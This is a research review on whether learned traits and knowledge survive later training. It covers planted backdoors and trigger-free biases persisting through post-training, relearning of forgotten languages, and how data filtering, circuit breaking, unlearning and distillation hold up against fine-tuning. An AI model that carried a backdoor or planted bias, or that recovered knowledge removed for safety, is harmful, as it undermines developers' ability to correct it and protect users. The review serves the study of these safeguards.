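The fourth behaviour that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger. They trained models to favour one side of a comparison, for example to favour HP printers over Epson printers or to say that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The bias persisted through post-training and appeared on questions the models had not seen. Ordinary post-training data seldom compares printers, so the bias may have persisted for the same reason as a backdoor with a rare trigger phrase. If so, an unwanted trait can persist without an artificial trigger as long as later training rarely covers the situations it concerns.

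Rarity in later text is not enough to preserve what a model has learned. Later text also seldom repeats a particular benchmark question, yet Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model largely forgot the answers they had inserted early in pretraining. They attribute a lasting effect to the inserted answers only for questions repeated 144 times. The model's advantage on single batches of ordinary text also faded, until its loss on them was about the same as that of a model that had never seen them. A backdoor benefits from repetition because every planted example teaches the same association, whereas each benchmark question is a separate fact.

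Backdoors are therefore a reasonable stand-in for narrow traits that a model learned from many consistent examples, such as a bias about one company or a bad habit in one kind of task, but a poor one for flattery or general dishonesty. A model can flatter in almost any conversation, so later training constantly affects that trait and may weaken or strengthen it, depending on which answers are rewarded. The broad misalignment in GPT-4o, even when tested with the coding cue, faded much more completely with training on ordinary conversation than the German backdoor did with training on ordinary text. However, the two experiments differed in too many ways for a direct comparison.

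The planted responses were also simpler than most traits that worry developers. Hu and colleagues taught their agents one fixed command and leave open whether behaviour that must adapt to its surroundings, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program, would last as long.

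## What remains of a forgotten language or of removed knowledge

Most of the backdoors that survived clean training still produced measurable behaviour. But when an ability vanishes from a model's output entirely, a researcher has to look inside the model or train it again to find out whether anything is left. The idea behind retraining dates back at least to 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

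### A speech model that forgets German

Adults born in Korea and adopted as children by Swedish or Dutch families have no conscious memory of Korean, but they relearn its sound contrasts unusually quickly. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) asked whether this requires a biological explanation. They gave artificial networks a similar experience, since a network's learning rate doesn't change with age unless someone changes it.

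Researchers trained speech-recognition models with 109 million weights on recordings in one language, then switched abruptly to another. In the main example, a model trained on German for about 8,400 updates, then only on French. It got 14% of words wrong at the time of the switch. The learning rate rose over the first 12,000 updates and then stayed at its peak. All the German training therefore took place below the peak rate and most of the French training at it, so small updates during the French training cannot explain why the model retained any German.

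German seemed to disappear quickly. The researchers connected the model's encoder, the part that processes sound, to a decoder trained to write German, and measured how often the pair correctly predicted the next piece of a word. Within 4,000 updates on French, accuracy fell to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when the audio was randomly shuffled, so the decoder was predicting almost entirely from the preceding text. In French the model reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

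The 25.9% doesn't prove that the encoder had lost its knowledge of German, because the old decoder could only read the encoder's original output format. An encoder that had kept some of that knowledge but changed its output format would fail the same test.

Plantinga and colleagues played 500 German recordings to each model and calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of recordings. They then correlated these similarities between models, which works even if two networks arrange their neurons differently. On a scale from 0% for a German and a French model to 100% for two models of the same language, the German-first models scored 8.3% in encoder layers 1 to 4. The other eight layers showed almost no trace of German.

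But a control that had learned English before French scored 6.3%, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily (2.9% to 13.7% and 2.4% to 10.2%). English and German are closely related, so much of the trace may be sound features they share. Probes for individual speech sounds distinguished the training histories better. In all six language combinations, probes on the early and middle layers identified sounds of the lost language more accurately than probes on the matching control.

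### Relearning German

The researchers then taught German to the finished models and counted the steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy. As a formula, the relearning savings are

savings = 1 − (steps the model needs) / (steps the control needs)

The German-first models needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than the English-first ones, with confidence intervals of about two percentage points either way. If a French-only model needs 1,000 steps, an English-first model needs about 983 and a German-first model needs 857.

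Similarity scores would have been misleading about this result. The English-first models had about three quarters of the German-first models' trace but only an eighth of their savings. Most of what made German easier to relearn was something the scores could not distinguish from experience with a related language.

To find where the savings came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of encoder layers between German-first and French-only models. They let the altered models readjust to French for 2,000 steps before teaching them German. Swapping layers 1 to 4 left the smallest difference between the two kinds of model. According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared, but the main text supports only the weaker claim that the swap removed a significant part of it.

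The researchers suggest that early layers resist change because the layers above depend on them. If the features that a network learned for German also work for French, training on French need not change them much, whereas it can easily overwrite the upper layers. However, more training on German did not always leave a stronger trace. The trace nearly doubled between 3,400 and 5,000 updates of first-language training, peaked by about 6,700 and then declined slightly in three of four language pairs.

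The savings were also modest, since the model still needed 86% of the steps that a French-only model did. French training had not removed German completely, but by this measure it had removed most of the benefit of having learned the language.

### Critical learning periods

The precedent for this work is an experiment on image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017). Each network trained on blurred images for the first part of a run and then on sharp ones for another 160 passes. A control trained only on the sharp images, for the same 160 passes. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up with the control, and its final error rate could be three times as high. A 40-pass period of blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, and little or none when it began after the network's accuracy had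 levelled off.

Other kinds of bad data were less harmful. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the task. The network trained on blurred images learned to work without fine detail, and its later layers developed on that basis. The middle layers, which would normally process such detail, stayed underdeveloped after training switched to sharp images.

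The critical period also appeared at a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer. A falling rate therefore cannot fully explain the critical period, though it might fully explain Liu and colleagues' results with code added late in training.

In both experiments, early data had lasting effects on low-level processing. Blur permanently reduced accuracy, but early German did no measurable harm to French. A model can reuse sound features from its first language when it learns a second, whereas blur trains a network to ignore fine detail that it will need later.

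The effect of training on upside-down images was easy to correct, but a high-level trait such as flattery may not be. The upright images contradicted the earlier ones on every pass, whereas ordinary text rarely contradicts a backdoor, which is also a high-level association.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Relearning matters in practice for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. A developer who does not want such a model to know something dangerous can either leave the relevant text out of pretraining or remove the knowledge afterwards.

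*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of mid-training data. The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are not dangerous but stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the mid-training ones. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one and did about as well on general benchmarks.

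The comparison method, circuit breaking, takes the finished model trained on unfiltered data and trains it further to scramble its activations when it processes text on the subject. Filtering and circuit breaking performed similarly on ordinary tests. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the model chose from a list of answers, and filtering did better when researchers scored each answer separately.

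The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the later removal methods withstood. Circuit breaking also wore off rapidly when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Recovery after training on Wikipedia is better evidence of suppression than fast relearning on biology text would be, because a model can't learn specialized virology from unrelated articles, so the facts that reappeared must have already been in the weights.

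O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the original training. Filtered models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, though circuit breaking made this harder. Combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to several attacks, but no combination withstood all of them.

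The researchers also added documents with false biology to mid-training, hoping to replace ignorance with wrong beliefs. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. Guessing was already a problem with the original test, where always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%.

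Filtering works less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini's study that had been trained on text without harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. They propose that precise knowledge comes from a few documents that a filter can remove, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests can arise without any particular document. If so, the benefits of the safe-only pretraining in Sam and colleagues' experiments would also be limited.

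Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data had a larger effect in larger models. Using medicine as a harmless substitute, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Some filters dropped whole documents and others only the medical tokens. At the largest size, the model with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the model did no better than an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. They also report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

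### Testing one fact by retraining on another

Relearning tests give weak evidence when they retrain a model on the same facts it is supposed to have lost, because the model will eventually learn them whether or not anything survived. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by dividing the facts into two independent groups, retraining on one and testing only on the other. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated event, so a rise in accuracy on the second group must come from information already in the weights.

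Their standard for removal is strict. A model that has lost the date of the World Health Organization's founding should have the same weights, apart from chance differences, as it would if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. Mathematically, the mutual information between the weights and the correct date is zero.

The study tested three methods of removing facts from Llama 3 8B. The first trains the model to assign lower probability to the facts, the second disrupts its activations, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the second group of facts after removal and retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, provided the removal had reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge also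 came back when the removal was strong enough to damage the model's general ability.

The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Disrupting activations still left a high recovery rate, but the other two methods brought it below 35%, which is close to complete removal. The questions had four options, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model with no trace of them would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

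*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that process both images and text. During unlearning, their performance collapsed much sooner on invented people and places, which researchers had added by fine-tuning, than on real ones. Experiments that add a trait by fine-tuning and then correct it, as in the work on emergent misalignment, may therefore overestimate how well the same correction would work on a trait from pretraining.

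Deeb and Roger's test can also miss surviving knowledge. If a correction hid each fact separately, in a different part of the network, uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The test also applies only to facts that are independent of each other, so it can't measure a skill such as programming.

### Training a new network on the corrected model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made a model's outputs nearly match those of a model that had never had the unwanted ability, in this case Korean. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the difference was close to zero.

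The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model did. The results were similar for arithmetic, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division. Even an almost perfect match in outputs therefore does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

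The new network can't access anything in the old one that doesn't affect the old one's outputs. In the two-weight model, the second weight of a new network trained only on answers to ordinary prompts would stay at zero.

A real developer would not have a model to imitate that was never exposed to the unwanted knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the original model, then trained a new network on the corrected model's outputs. This technique is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The new network relearned the lost ability much more slowly than the corrected model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

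Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the corrected model partially and repairing it by distillation. If θ is the vector of corrected weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

This is the shrink-and-perturb operation that Ash and Adams used on warm-started image classifiers. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = β = 1 it is an entirely new network. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining with perfect filtering, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

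The method was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about two billion weights. It slowed relearning, but the score on general knowledge fell by nearly 5% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage used too little text, equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

### When relearning is slower than learning

Relearning savings can also be negative. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of pretraining, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of those documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles the finished models then needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. RMU is the method of disrupting activations that Deeb and Roger also tested.

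| Model size | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression throughout | Suppression ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
| 224M | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521M | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

With the filtered model as the control, the largest suppressed model had savings of 1 − 20.36, or about −19, meaning that it was harder to teach than a model that had not seen the documents. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because training can make a subject harder to learn as well as remove what the model knows about it. Deeb and Roger had raised this objection to using relearning speed as a test, since some methods are designed specifically to slow fine-tuning.

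Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already missed most of the medical text, so there was little for RMU to remove. Their comparison shows that suppression during pretraining made medicine harder to learn than applying RMU afterwards did, but it doesn't test removal from a model that knew medicine well.

The token counts are also surprisingly small compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with factual questions. The unfiltered model that set the target had not been fine-tuned on medical articles, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such articles are written. The largest suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions when the experiment ended.

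Suppression that looked strong could also fade quickly under fine-tuning. In one comparison at 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the optimizer's running averages. This raised the loss on medical articles by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate, but almost all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as filtering alone.

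Glarou and Jaggi also varied the timing, but unlike Sam and colleagues, they kept the number of suppression steps fixed. At 224 million parameters, the model needed 4.1 times as many tokens as the filtered control when suppression began at the start of pretraining, and 6.8 times as many when it began 60% of the way through. At 521 million, the ratios were 13.5 and 16.0. Starting late was somewhat more effective but did more damage to biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. The late steps were also closer together and more recent, and each model had only one pretraining seed.

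### Choosing the control

The bilingual model in Lee's experiment had learned Korean letters and common words as well as grammar, and any of these could have made relearning faster. To test whether savings can be specific to a single fact, Zhou (*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, 2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium".

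Each fact had three possible histories. In one, the model learned the correct statement. In another, it saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never together. In the third, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak, which gave it practice with the question but not the answer. Every fact went through all three histories across the runs, so differences in difficulty between facts could not affect the comparison. The model then trained on about 3,000 new facts and forgot much of what it had learned.

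The model relearned facts it had once learned correctly about 0.69 of a step faster than it learned facts whose parts it had seen separately. A new fact took 3.7 to 4.0 steps, so the difference was about 18% of the steps needed to learn one. This percentage isn't quite comparable with the 14% for German, because it divides by the steps for a new fact rather than the control's steps. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage. The faster relearning therefore seems to come from the association itself rather than from familiar words or practice with the question.

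The forgetting was only partial. When relearning began, the model still gave the correct answer odds about one and a half times as high if it had once learned the fact. The advantage in relearning remained after two statistical adjustments for this head start, but adjustment is less convincing than a comparison with equal starting odds. Zhou could close the gap in starting odds almost completely only by damaging the model so badly that its perplexity on the new text rose to about 1,900.

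Without a control, researchers can mistake ordinary learning in a relearning test for memory. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes an image classifier retrained from scratch without one of ten classes. An earlier relearning test raised its accuracy on the missing class from zero to between 20% and 89%, although the classifier had no knowledge of that class to recover. The retraining text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that recovery depends more on similar sentence structure than on a shared topic.

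A control also has to allow for chance differences between runs. Zhou had planned to treat two training histories as equivalent if a measure of the distance between their models' predictions fell below 0.03. No distance was that small, but even models with the same history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart. Two models that had never learned a fact would therefore also have failed the test.
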